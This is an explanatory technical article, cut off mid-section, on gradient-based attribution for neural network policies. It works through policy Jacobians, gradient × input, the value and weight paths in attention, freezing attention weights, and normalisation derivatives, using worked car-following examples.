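# Gradient-based attribution of a neural network policy's actions to input concepts

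## Policies, input concepts and the derivative that links them

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by taking the derivative of that output with respect to each input and turning the derivatives into scores, one per input. When the network controls an agent, such as a game player, a robot or a self-driving car, the output is an action, and the scores indicate how much each thing the agent observed contributed to that action.

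An agent's *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions. For example, the policy of a car on a motorway receives an *observation* many times a second, which here consists of four numbers: the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed (how fast that gap is shrinking) and the offset from the centre of the lane. The policy returns an *action* with two components, a steering angle in degrees and braking in metres per second squared. We write the observation as a vector $x$, the action as a vector $u$ and the policy as $u = \pi(x)$.

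Each of these four inputs is an *input concept*, a quantity that people have a name for and that the action may depend on. Many policies have no such inputs. The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) receive each video frame as an 80-by-80 greyscale image, which makes 6,400 inputs that mean little individually. A concept such as "position of the ball" then exists only inside the network, if at all, and extracting it takes additional methods. The car is the easier case, and it is realistic. In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with three named inputs (speed, spacing and relative speed) and one output, the acceleration of the following car.

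A policy may also output a distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy deterministic if all the probability is on a single action and stochastic otherwise. The inputs to a stochastic policy determine the distribution but not which action is drawn from it, so one differentiates the distribution's parameters. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) train simulated characters to walk, run and do backflips. During training, they draw each action from a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output and whose variance is fixed at 0.01. This noise doesn't change the derivative of the mean.

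### The policy Jacobian

The *policy Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of all partial derivatives of the action with respect to the observation:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The Jacobian has one row per action component and one column per input, so the car's Jacobian is two by four. Suppose that at one observation the braking row is 0.1 for own speed, −0.05 for the gap, 0.3 for closing speed and 0 for lane offset. The second entry means that, at this observation, one more metre of gap lowers braking by 0.05 metres per second squared if own speed, closing speed and lane offset stay the same.

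A derivative is a slope at a point, and in an ordinary network the slopes change from one observation to the next. Xie and colleagues designed an exception, the Linear Policy Net. It computes a matrix $K$ from the reference motion alone and multiplies the character's state by it, so the Jacobian with respect to the state is $K$ whatever state the character is in.

The condition "if the others stay as they are" is easier to overlook. Closing speed is the car's own speed minus the speed of the car ahead, so raising own speed while closing speed stays fixed means that *both* cars go faster. If only the follower speeds up, both inputs rise together and braking grows by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for each extra metre per second. The same sum appears in traffic theory. Let $f_v$, $f_s$ and $f_{\Delta v}$ be the derivatives of acceleration with respect to speed, spacing and relative speed. Wang and colleagues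 use the criterion $f_v + f_{\Delta v} < 0$ and $f_s > 0$ for a car to settle down after a small disturbance. Acceleration is braking with the sign reversed, so the example policy's derivatives are −0.1, 0.05 and −0.3, which meet the criterion.

It fails a second test. For a disturbance to shrink as it travels back through a line of cars, the same three numbers must satisfy

$$f_v^2 - 2f_s + 2 f_v f_{\Delta v} > 0$$

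and here the left side is 0.01 − 0.10 + 0.06 = −0.03. If these slopes also hold in steady traffic, each car recovers from a disturbance but a column of them amplifies it into a traffic wave. Every entry has the sign a sensible driver would want, and the trouble lies in their relative size.

Even the sign of a derivative is hard to interpret without knowing how the input is defined. Wang and colleagues want acceleration to fall as relative speed rises, whereas *RACER* (2023), a similar neural car-following model, has a training penalty meant to keep the derivative of acceleration with respect to relative speed from becoming negative. The two requirements agree if relative speed means the speed of approach in Wang and colleagues' work and the speed at which the car ahead pulls away in *RACER*, and they are hard to reconcile otherwise.

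### Units decide which entry looks large

In the braking row, closing speed has the largest entry in magnitude and the gap has the smallest. Recording the gap in kilometres instead of metres changes its entry from −0.05 to −50, making it by far the largest in magnitude, although the car drives exactly as before.

The usual remedy is to measure each input in units of its typical variation, which multiplies each derivative by the input's standard deviation. If own speed typically varies by 8 metres per second, the gap by 15 metres and closing speed by 2 metres per second, the entries become 0.8, −0.75 and 0.6. Closing speed drops from first to last, and the gap rises from last to second. Neither ranking is the true one, because each depends on how the inputs are measured. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by defining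 sensitivity only after fixing how to measure the size of a perturbation and the resulting variation in the output.

Inputs are often scaled during preprocessing, where the scaling is easy to miss. Greydanus and colleagues rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1; an otherwise identical agent that read values from 0 to 255 would have derivatives 255 times smaller. Comparisons down a column have the same problem, since steering is measured in degrees and braking is not. Units also affect any single number that summarises the whole matrix. Xie and colleagues penalise the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$, because a policy with large entries turns small variations in the state into jittery motion. The penalty works well in training, with the same weight in all their experiments. But the state contains positions, angles and velocities, so the sum depends on their units, and it is a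 poor guide to which input matters most.

### From stages to one matrix

A neural policy computes its action in stages. Take one with four:

1. an attention stage, which mixes information from several input items using weights that it computes from those items;
2. a normalisation stage, which rescales the resulting vector to a standard size;
3. a linear layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ of learned weights;
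4. an output nonlinearity, which keeps steering and braking within their limits.

The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the whole as the product of the derivatives of the stages, with the last stage on the left:

$$J = J_{\text{out}} \; W \; J_{\text{norm}} \; J_{\text{att}}$$

Each factor is itself a Jacobian, evaluated at the values that reach that stage for the present observation.

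*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) calculates this derivative for a small network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each. At an input of 0.5, the first-layer neurons have derivatives of 0.740 and −0.238 with respect to the input. The first neuron of the second layer weights their outputs by 0.8 and −0.4, so the derivative of its weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.740 + (−0.4) × (−0.238), or about 0.687. Multiplying this by the slope of the neuron's activation function at that point, about 0.676, gives the derivative that Moon reports, 0.464. The result is a sum over the two paths from the input to the neuron, with each path contributing the product of its weights and slopes.

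Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative of any fully connected or convolutional network as such a sum over paths. They exclude networks that multiply two computed quantities. Attention does this when it multiplies content by weights, since both depend on the input, so its Jacobian contains more than the attention weights. Because $J$ is a product, a factor close to zero at any stage removes everything before that stage from $J$, however much the action depends on it.

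Automatic differentiation, which is built into all common neural-network software, computes these products. It breaks the computation into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines them by the chain rule. In reverse mode, the program first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values. It then starts at one output, sets the derivative of that output with respect to itself to 1, and works backward to the inputs. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) explains that one backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian. The car's network needs two backward passes, one for steering and one for braking, and would still need two if it had 6,400 inputs.

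*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing each row of the Jacobian typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once. In its timing test on a function of 50 variables, the reverse mode took about twice as long as one evaluation, while changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, and recomputing took almost 29 times as long. The reverse mode needs extra memory because the program has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them.

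### Three questions about one action

A passenger who asks "why is the car braking?" might want to know any of three things: how the braking would respond if the situation were slightly different, how much of the present braking each input accounts for, or why the car is braking harder than a moment ago. The answers can differ a great deal, even for a very simple policy. Let braking be

$$0.1 \times \text{own speed} - 0.05 \times \text{gap} + 0.3 \times \text{closing speed} - 0.2$$

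which has the same slopes as before.

| Input | A moment ago | Now | Gradient | Gradient × input | Share in the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed (m/s) | 26.5 | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.15 |
| Gap (m) | 33 | 30 | −0.05 | −1.5 | 0.15 |
| Closing speed (m/s) | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Braking (m/s²), or sum of scores | 1.4 | 2.0 | – | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The gradient, which is the row of $J$ for braking, measures how sensitive the action is to small changes in the concepts at the current input. An engineer can use it to predict the effect of sensor noise, and an attacker can use it to find the smallest disturbance that changes the action. It does not explain the action itself. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) illustrate the difference in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, even though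 they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster".

The simplest way to calculate each input's share of an action is *gradient × input*, which multiplies the derivative by the input's present value. Ancona and colleagues use two investments to show why the multiplication matters. Suppose the capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is nearly ten times larger for the second, so the next dollar is better invested there. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. In the car example, own speed likewise overtakes closing speed when each gradient is multiplied by its input.

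In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The score therefore compares the input with a reference input, called the *baseline*, which here is zero. Zero is a natural baseline for an investment, but for a gap it means touching the bumper of the car ahead. The −1.5 in the table means that the policy brakes less at a 30-metre gap than it would at contact. The scores add up to 2.2, which is the current braking (2.0) minus the braking at the all-zero observation (−0.2). Scores that add up to this difference satisfy *completeness*.

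Preprocessing can move the baseline without anyone noticing. If the engineer subtracts the average gap, say 50 metres, before feeding the input to the network, and adjusts the constant so that the car drives exactly as before, zero now stands for an average gap. The score for the gap becomes −0.05 × (30 − 50) = +1.0, so the same gap at the same moment now counts for braking instead of against it. Multiplying the derivative by the input makes the score independent of units, since switching from metres to kilometres divides the input by 1,000 and multiplies the derivative by 1,000, but the score still depends on the choice of zero.

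When the question is why the action changed between two observations, the earlier observation is the obvious baseline, and each input's score is the derivative multiplied by the change in that input. Closing speed accounts for the whole net increase of 0.6 in braking, because the contributions of the shrinking gap and the car's falling speed cancel. The car's own speed has the largest share in the braking itself but a slightly negative share in the change.

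These sums are exact because the example policy is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they compare agree on every subset of inputs only for models that behave linearly. In a real network, the gradient at one end of a change can be a poor estimate of the change's total effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then flattens. The gradient at the end point is zero, so the only input that changed receives no attribution for the rise. The same problem occurs with a car whose brakes are already at their limit. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

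### From image classifiers to agents

The technique came to agents from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a single backward pass through an image classifier to compute the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, then displayed the magnitudes as a "saliency map". They credited Baehrens and others (2010) with similar earlier work on explaining individual classification decisions.

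Wang, Schaul and colleagues applied the method to game-playing agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015, published 2016). Their network has two branches, one that estimates how good the present situation is and one that estimates how much better each action is than the others. For the Atari driving game Enduro, they computed the Jacobian of each branch with respect to the input video. The resulting maps are of value estimates, so they relate only indirectly to the agent's action, which is the one with the highest estimate.

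Later work applied the same method to policies directly. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) defines Jacobian saliency as $|\partial f / \partial s_i|$, where $s_i$ is an input feature and $f$ comes either from an action's estimated value or from the policy's distribution over actions. The absolute value is a convention from image classification, where a map only has to show which pixels matter. It removes the sign, which is why Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison. The loss is serious in the motorway example, because a map of absolute values would mark both the gap and the closing speed as relevant to braking without showing that a larger gap calls for less braking and a higher closing speed for more.

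## Attention: how a concept acts through content and through weights

An attention stage computes its weights from the same items that it mixes, so changing a concept changes both the content being mixed and the weight of each item. Even the sign of the concept's derivative can depend on whether the calculation includes both effects.

### Queries, keys and values

Suppose that each concept reaches the attention stage as a vector $x_i$, called a *token*. The stage multiplies every token by two learned matrices, which gives the token a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. The value is the content that the token adds to the output. The key helps determine how much that content counts: the stage takes the dot product of the key with a *query* $q$, a vector of the same length $d$, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$ to get a score $s_i$. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add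 up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad y = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts a single attention head of this kind on top of an already trained policy. In the paper's aircraft-control task, the head has four concept tokens (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) and one learned query for each of its two outputs (pitch and roll). The queries are fixed after training. In the more common *self-attention*, the queries are also computed from the tokens.

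### The value path and the weight path

A small change in the input changes the values by $dv_i$ and the scores by $ds_i$. By the product rule, the output changes by $\sum_i a_i\,dv_i + \sum_i v_i\,da_i$. The weights always add up to 1, so one weight can grow only if others shrink, and the derivative of the softmax reflects this:

$$da_i = a_i \Big( ds_i - \sum_k a_k\, ds_k \Big)$$

A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the score changes. Substituting this into the product rule and collecting terms gives

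$$dy = \sum_i a_i\, dv_i + \sum_i a_i\, ds_i\, (v_i - y)$$

The first sum is the *value path*, the effect of changing the content with the weights held fixed. The second is the *weight path*, the effect of changing the weights with the content held fixed. The factor $(v_i - y)$ means that raising a token's score moves the output toward that token's value. If the value equals the output, a small change in the score has no effect.

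When the query depends on the input, each score changes for two reasons:

$$ds_i = \frac{q \cdot dk_i + k_i \cdot dq}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The extra term, $k_i \cdot dq$, can change every score at once, because every score is computed from the same query. It is zero in the head that Rountree and colleagues use.

### A slope that changes sign

For example, a driving policy might rate two hazards, the car ahead at 2 and a pedestrian at 0, and use each rating $x_i$ as both the score and the value of that hazard's token. The attention weights $a_i$ are then 0.881 and 0.119, so the output $y$ is 1.762. This output is an overall hazard rating, which later stages turn into braking. Because the score and value both equal $x_i$, the slope of $y$ with respect to each rating is $a_i(1 + x_i - y)$.

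| | Car ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 | 0 |
| Slope through the value path | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Slope through the weight path | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| Full slope | 1.091 | −0.091 |

*Freezing* the weights means treating them as constants when taking derivatives, which leaves only the value path. The pedestrian's slope is +0.119 with the weights frozen, but its full slope is −0.091. The full slope, not the frozen one, predicts how the policy responds to a small change. As the pedestrian's rating rises slightly above zero, weight shifts from the car ahead to the pedestrian, and this shift lowers the output more than the pedestrian's own rating raises it. The frozen slope therefore hides something an engineer would want to know, which is that this policy would brake a little less as a pedestrian began to matter.

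For a large change, however, the frozen slope can be more accurate than the full slope. If the pedestrian's rating rises from 0 to 2, both values are 2, so the output is 2 whatever the weights are, a rise of 0.238. The frozen slope predicts exactly that rise (2 × 0.119), while the full slope predicts a fall of 0.182. The exact match is specific to this end point, but the full slope predicts the wrong direction whenever the pedestrian's rating ends above about 1.3. The output falls at first as the rating grows, then exceeds its starting value beyond that point.

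### Splitting a larger change exactly

A finite change also divides into a value part and a weight part, without any approximation. Let a prime mark quantities after the change. Then

$$\Delta y = \sum_i a_i'\, \Delta v_i + \sum_i v_i\, \Delta a_i$$

This version combines the change in values with the new weights. It is equally correct to use the old weights, provided that the weight part then uses the new values:

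$$\Delta y = \sum_i a_i\, \Delta v_i + \sum_i v_i'\, \Delta a_i$$

When the pedestrian's rating rises from 0 to 1, the weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the output falls by about 0.03, to 1.731. If the value part is calculated with the new weights, it is 0.269 and the weight part is −0.299. With the old weights, the value part is 0.119 and the weight part is −0.150.

The two versions differ by $\sum_i \Delta a_i \Delta v_i$, here 0.150. This interaction exists because the pedestrian's content and weight grow together, and nothing in the network determines which path it belongs to. The interaction counts toward whichever is changed second, the weights or the values. Averaging the two orders gives 0.194 and −0.225. This convention treats both paths equally and is the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, applied to two contributors.

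Where the interaction is counted can affect how one interprets an experiment. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a language model's internal activations at one of ten positions and ask the model to name the position. They split the change in the output of certain attention heads into a value part and a weight part, and compute the value part with the new weights, so it includes the interaction. Removing the value part hurt accuracy more than removing the weight part in all three model families they tested, but some of that difference may come from the interaction.

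### Setting one concept to zero

Rountree and colleagues work out what happens in their attention head when one concept vector is set to zero, the implicit baseline of gradient × input and a seemingly natural way to encode the concept's absence. The matrices that produce keys and values have no added constants, so the vector's key and value are both zero. The zero value adds no content to the output, but the zero key gives a score of zero, and since $e^0 = 1$, the token keeps a positive weight.

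The pedestrian rated 0 is such a token, and it still receives 11.9 percent of the attention weight. Deleting the token would raise the output from 1.762 to 2. Gradient × input gives the pedestrian a score of zero whether or not the attention weights are frozen, because it multiplies the slope by a rating of zero.

Zeroing concept $j$ leaves the scores of the other concepts alone and changes only the denominator that all the weights share. Every other weight is therefore multiplied by the same factor,

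$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k}}{\sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_k} + 1}$$

and the drop in the head's output, before any later nonlinearity, is exactly

$$y - y' = a_j v_j + (1 - \gamma)(y - a_j v_j)$$

With the hazards rated 2 and 1, zeroing the pedestrian removes its contribution of 0.269 but multiplies the weight of the car ahead by 1.205, which adds 0.299. The output rises from 1.731 to 1.762, even though the pedestrian's contribution was positive. The amounts 0.269 and 0.299 are the value and weight parts found above with the new weights, since this is the same change in reverse.

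Zeroing a concept that has a negative score increases its weight, because $e^{s_j}$ rises to 1, and lowers the weights of all the other concepts. Zeroing a concept therefore doesn't have the same effect as removing it from the list. Zero is still a well-defined baseline in this head, because when every concept is zero, the weights are equal and the output is constant.

### Why the scores no longer add up

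In the original example, with ratings of 2 and 0, gradient × input attributes 2 × 1.091 = 2.182 to the car ahead and 0 to the pedestrian. The output is 1.762 and would be 0 if both ratings were 0, so the attributions exceed the change in output by 0.420 and completeness fails.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, trace this excess to a covariance. Let $R$ stand for a gradient × input score, $x_i$ for the tokens that supply keys and values, $x'_j$ for the tokens that supply queries, $y_j$ for the outputs of the head and $f$ for the output of the whole network. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

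$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between scores and tokens, with each token weighted by its attention weight for output $j$. The proposition assumes that scores and tokens average to zero under those weights, but the more general equation in the paper's appendix gives the same covariances. The factor of 2 appears because each score depends on a key token and a query token, and the covariance enters once for each.

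The hazard example has a constant query, so the covariance enters only once. Scores and values both equal the ratings, so the covariance is the weighted variance of the ratings, which is the mean square, 3.523, minus the squared mean, 3.103. The result, 0.420, is the whole excess. In a trained network the covariance is unlikely to vanish, because the network computes the scores from the same tokens it averages. Some heads therefore receive too much credit and others too little.

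### The case for freezing

The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose is to freeze the attention weights and then apply gradient × input as usual. With constant weights, the head is a linear function of its values, so the covariance disappears. The car ahead now scores 2 × 0.881 = 1.762, which is the entire output. In code, the change is one instruction per head that blocks the derivative from passing through the weights, and the calculation gets slightly faster. (The same paper also freezes part of the normalisation stage.)

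*DAVE* (2026), a method for image transformers, is based on a similar argument, that the input gradient mixes the transformation the network applies to a given input with the way that transformation varies with the input. It separates the two, discards the variation, and uses the rest as the attribution.

The evidence is mixed on whether frozen scores also identify the important inputs better. For text, Ali and colleagues started from a sentence of "unknown" markers, restored the original words in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct class. They ran similar tests on graph data. Freezing only attention improved the area under the resulting curve on six of nine datasets, made no difference on one and slightly worsened it on two. The largest gain was 0.025, so making the attention stage complete does little by itself to improve the ranking.

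The gain from freezing attention looks larger in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts attribution as a two-player game that runs backward through the network. It tested attribution on an image classifier by measuring how much of it fell inside the object's outline. This localisation score was 0.711 with frozen attention and 0.624 when the full gradient passed through the attention block. Both scores come from settings selected for good localisation.

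A classifier may use the background, however, so a good attribution *should* then fall partly outside the object. Localisation scores also call for caution because, as *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame does extremely well on a common localisation test when objects are large and centred, even though it ignores the image. *Playing the Network Backward* includes a different test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how much of the classifier's score remains. On this test, the best-localising version of the game scored 7.48, worse than AttnLRP's 6.43 (lower is better). AttnLRP sends credit through the softmax instead of freezing it, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing.

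*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two treatments of attention more directly. It measures how well each agrees with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and reruns the model. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, scores with frozen attention agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP's did. The advantage came mainly from the middle and late layers; in early layers, sending credit through the weights could work better. AttnLRP also did better than frozen attention on tests that insert or delete many words in order of importance.

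Freezing the attention weights matches leave-one-out more closely than differentiating through them, even though removing a word changes those weights. You et al. explain that the linear estimate of this change is poor. For example, when scores are large but similar, the weights look nearly uniform, and the local slope is a poor predictor of what happens when an input is removed. Omitting the weight path can then produce a smaller error than estimating it badly, as it did when the pedestrian's rating rose from 0 to 2.

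A further difficulty is that AttnLRP divides credit equally between a weight and the value it multiplies. You et al. use the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show that the result then depends on the order of multiplication. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the factors to zero would remove all 24. AttnLRP also does not restore completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that its rule for the softmax is gradient × input applied to that layer, and that this rule does not preserve the total.

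### Why attention weights are not an attribution

With frozen attention, a token's score is the product of its attention weight, its value and the slope of the action with respect to the head's output. Many papers show only the attention weights, which leaves out the other two factors. The weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a reason to brake from a reason to accelerate. They also add up to 1 however much the head affects the action, and the pedestrian with a rating of zero still gets a weight of 0.119.

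*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a well-known objection to using attention weights as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. The review also reports that removing tokens with high weights often made little difference, while removing tokens with low weights was sometimes catastrophic. In the word-restoring test of Ali and colleagues, last-layer attention weights scored 0.712 on one set of film reviews, compared with 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for ordinary gradient × input. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, scored barely higher than last-layer weights, at 0.713, and still leaves out the values.

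Attention weights can still help predict how much a model's output depends on its input. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses features of these weights to predict this dependence for each region of an image. This is plausible because the weights control how strongly the value path transmits a change. The paper calls its formula a heuristic approximation because it omits the terms that pass through the keys and queries.

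### What frozen attention cannot detect

Freezing the attention weights makes attribution miss the entire effect of a concept that acts only by redirecting attention. Suppose the policy has a token for the car ahead with a value of 0.5 and a token for a pedestrian with a value of 3, both in units of braking. A third input, a flag for school zones, enters only the query. When the flag is 0, the car ahead has a weight of 0.881 and the pedestrian 0.119. When the flag is 1, these weights swap. Turning the flag on raises braking from 0.80 to 2.70 with no change in the other inputs.

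Frozen attention gives the school-zone flag an attribution of exactly zero. The attributions of the two tokens still add up to 2.70, so a completeness check does not reveal that an input is missing. The full gradient does give the flag a nonzero attribution. If the difference between the tokens' attention scores varies linearly with the flag, gradient × input with the flag on gives it 1.05, a little over half of its actual effect of 1.90. The attributions of all three inputs then add up to 3.75, well above the braking they are meant to explain.

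Language models provide real cases of this kind. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines how a model gets from "large" to "small" when the prompt asks for the opposite. Five pairs of keys and queries account for 80 percent of the attribution from the features for "large" to the answer. Features for the word "opposite" are among the main influences on the keys, so that word acts partly by helping to determine where attention goes. Zou and colleagues changed attention directly, leaving the altered activation where it was and redirecting one or two heads to a different position. On average across their test settings, that other position became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in one.

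Researchers who freeze attention often acknowledge this limit. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations inside an image generator, holds the attention probabilities constant and acknowledges that its graphs explain where information flows but not why the model attends there. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing line of work on why models attend where they do.

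Freezing attention is therefore a reasonable way to divide up the content of an action that the policy has already chosen, but a poor way to show that a concept has no influence. A concept whose influence runs entirely through the attention weights also scores zero. Showing that a concept has no influence requires including the weight path and estimating it well.

### Saturated attention and AtP*

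The full gradient can miss the weight path too. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0 and scores 8 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.9997, and the derivative of the output with respect to its score is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.0003. The softmax is *saturated*, so small changes in the score hardly affect the weight. If the first token's score falls from 8 to −8, the output drops by 0.999, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a drop of only 0.005.

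Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found this failure in language models. Activation patching measures how much an internal component contributes to a model's behaviour by replacing the component's activation with its value from a different prompt and running the rest of the model again. This takes at least one run per component, and a large model has billions of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient. It often ranked keys and queries low when their true effect was large, and in many of these cases patching changed the attention weights a great deal.

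Their correction replaces only the step that the gradient estimates badly. For a patched key or query, it

1. recomputes the softmax with the patched key or query to get the exact new attention weights;
2. subtracts the original weights from the new ones;
3. multiplies the differences by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and adds up the results.

In the example with scores of 8 and 0, this correction gives the right answer, a drop of 0.999, because the output depends linearly on the weights. In a full network, the method still approximates the later layers linearly. Correcting all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of missed components in a test on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. AtP* includes a second correction for components whose direct effect nearly cancels their effect through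 later layers. It blocks the gradient at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a cancellation in one estimate does not hide the component in all of them.

Other methods keep the gradient but make it less local. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adjusts the softmax during the backward pass only. In the version that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes, the method divides the scores by 2 before computing the derivative, which makes the weights less extreme. In the saturated example, this raises the predicted drop from 0.005 to 0.14, which is still far too small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a single attention weight, averaging the softmax derivative over 64 steps as all the scores rise from zero to their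 actual values. The path passes through the region where the softmax is still responsive, so the saturated end point no longer determines the result.

A policy with a few named concepts needs none of these approximations at the attention stage. Recomputing four or ten weights after changing one concept takes almost no time. The exact split then shows how much of the resulting change came through content and how much through redirected attention, provided the analyst states which order the split uses.

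## Normalisation: why contributions can cancel to zero

A normalisation stage divides a vector by a measure of its size. Each entry affects the divisor and therefore every entry of the output. As a result, gradient × input scores calculated through the stage add up to almost exactly zero, however large the output is.

### RMSNorm, LayerNorm and their derivatives

*RMSNorm* divides each of the $n$ entries of a vector $x$ by their root mean square $r$:

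$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

*LayerNorm* subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Implementations add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ under the square root so that the divisor is never zero, and usually multiply each output entry by a learned gain. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that software can merge the gain and the subtraction of the mean into neighbouring layers because both are linear, unlike the division.

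The derivative of $r$ with respect to $x_j$ is $x_j/(nr)$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{n r^3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{n r^2}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The term with the identity matrix $I$ is the effect of changing an entry while the divisor stays the same, and the other term is the effect of the change in the divisor. Multiplying the Jacobian by $x$ gives zero, because $x^\top x = n r^2$. The reason is simple: doubling every entry also doubles $r$, which leaves $y$ as it was.

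For LayerNorm, the same steps give

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{n} - \frac{y y^\top}{n}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $y$ is the output before any gain. LayerNorm ignores two kinds of change: adding the same number to every entry, and stretching all deviations from the mean by the same factor. A vector with two entries can't change in any other way, so LayerNorm turns every pair of unequal numbers into −1 and 1, and its Jacobian is zero throughout.

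In the four-stage policy described earlier, normalisation follows attention. A concept that makes the attention output longer without changing its direction therefore does not affect the action, so its entries in the policy Jacobian are zero.

### Two answers for the same vector

Suppose RMSNorm receives $x = (3, 4)$ and the policy brakes in proportion to its first output, $y_1$. The root mean square of $x$ is 3.536, so $y_1 = 3/3.536 = 0.849$. The derivatives of $y_1$ are 0.181 with respect to $x_1$ and −0.136 with respect to $x_2$.

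| | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_2 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, scale frozen | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Fall in $y_1$ if the entry becomes zero | 0.849 | −0.566 | – |

The full gradient is suited to predicting how braking responds to a small change. Raising $x_2$ from 4 to 4.1 lowers $y_1$ by 0.013, which the full gradient predicts closely, while the frozen version predicts no change. The zero sum means that braking depends on the ratio of the two entries, not on their overall size.

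Freezing the scale is appropriate for a different question, which is where the content of $y_1$ came from, given the divisor that the policy used. All of it came from $x_1$.

Neither the frozen score nor the full gradient reliably predicts the effect of removing an input. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $y_1$ by exactly the frozen score. But setting $x_2$ to zero raises $y_1$ by 0.566, which is close to the full-gradient estimate, and the frozen score does not capture this increase.

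The two sets of scores have a simple relation. If $F_i$ is the frozen score of entry $i$ for any later output, the full score is

$$R_i = F_i - \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_k x_k^2} \sum_k F_k$$

Differentiating through the scale thus subtracts the full total from the scores, with each entry's share proportional to its square. Here $x_2$ has 64 percent of the squared length, so its score falls by 64 percent of 0.849. A large entry can get a large negative score even if it affects the output only through the scale.

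### Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.2

Ali and colleagues state the cancellation for LayerNorm as their Proposition 3.2. With $R$ again standing for a gradient × input score,

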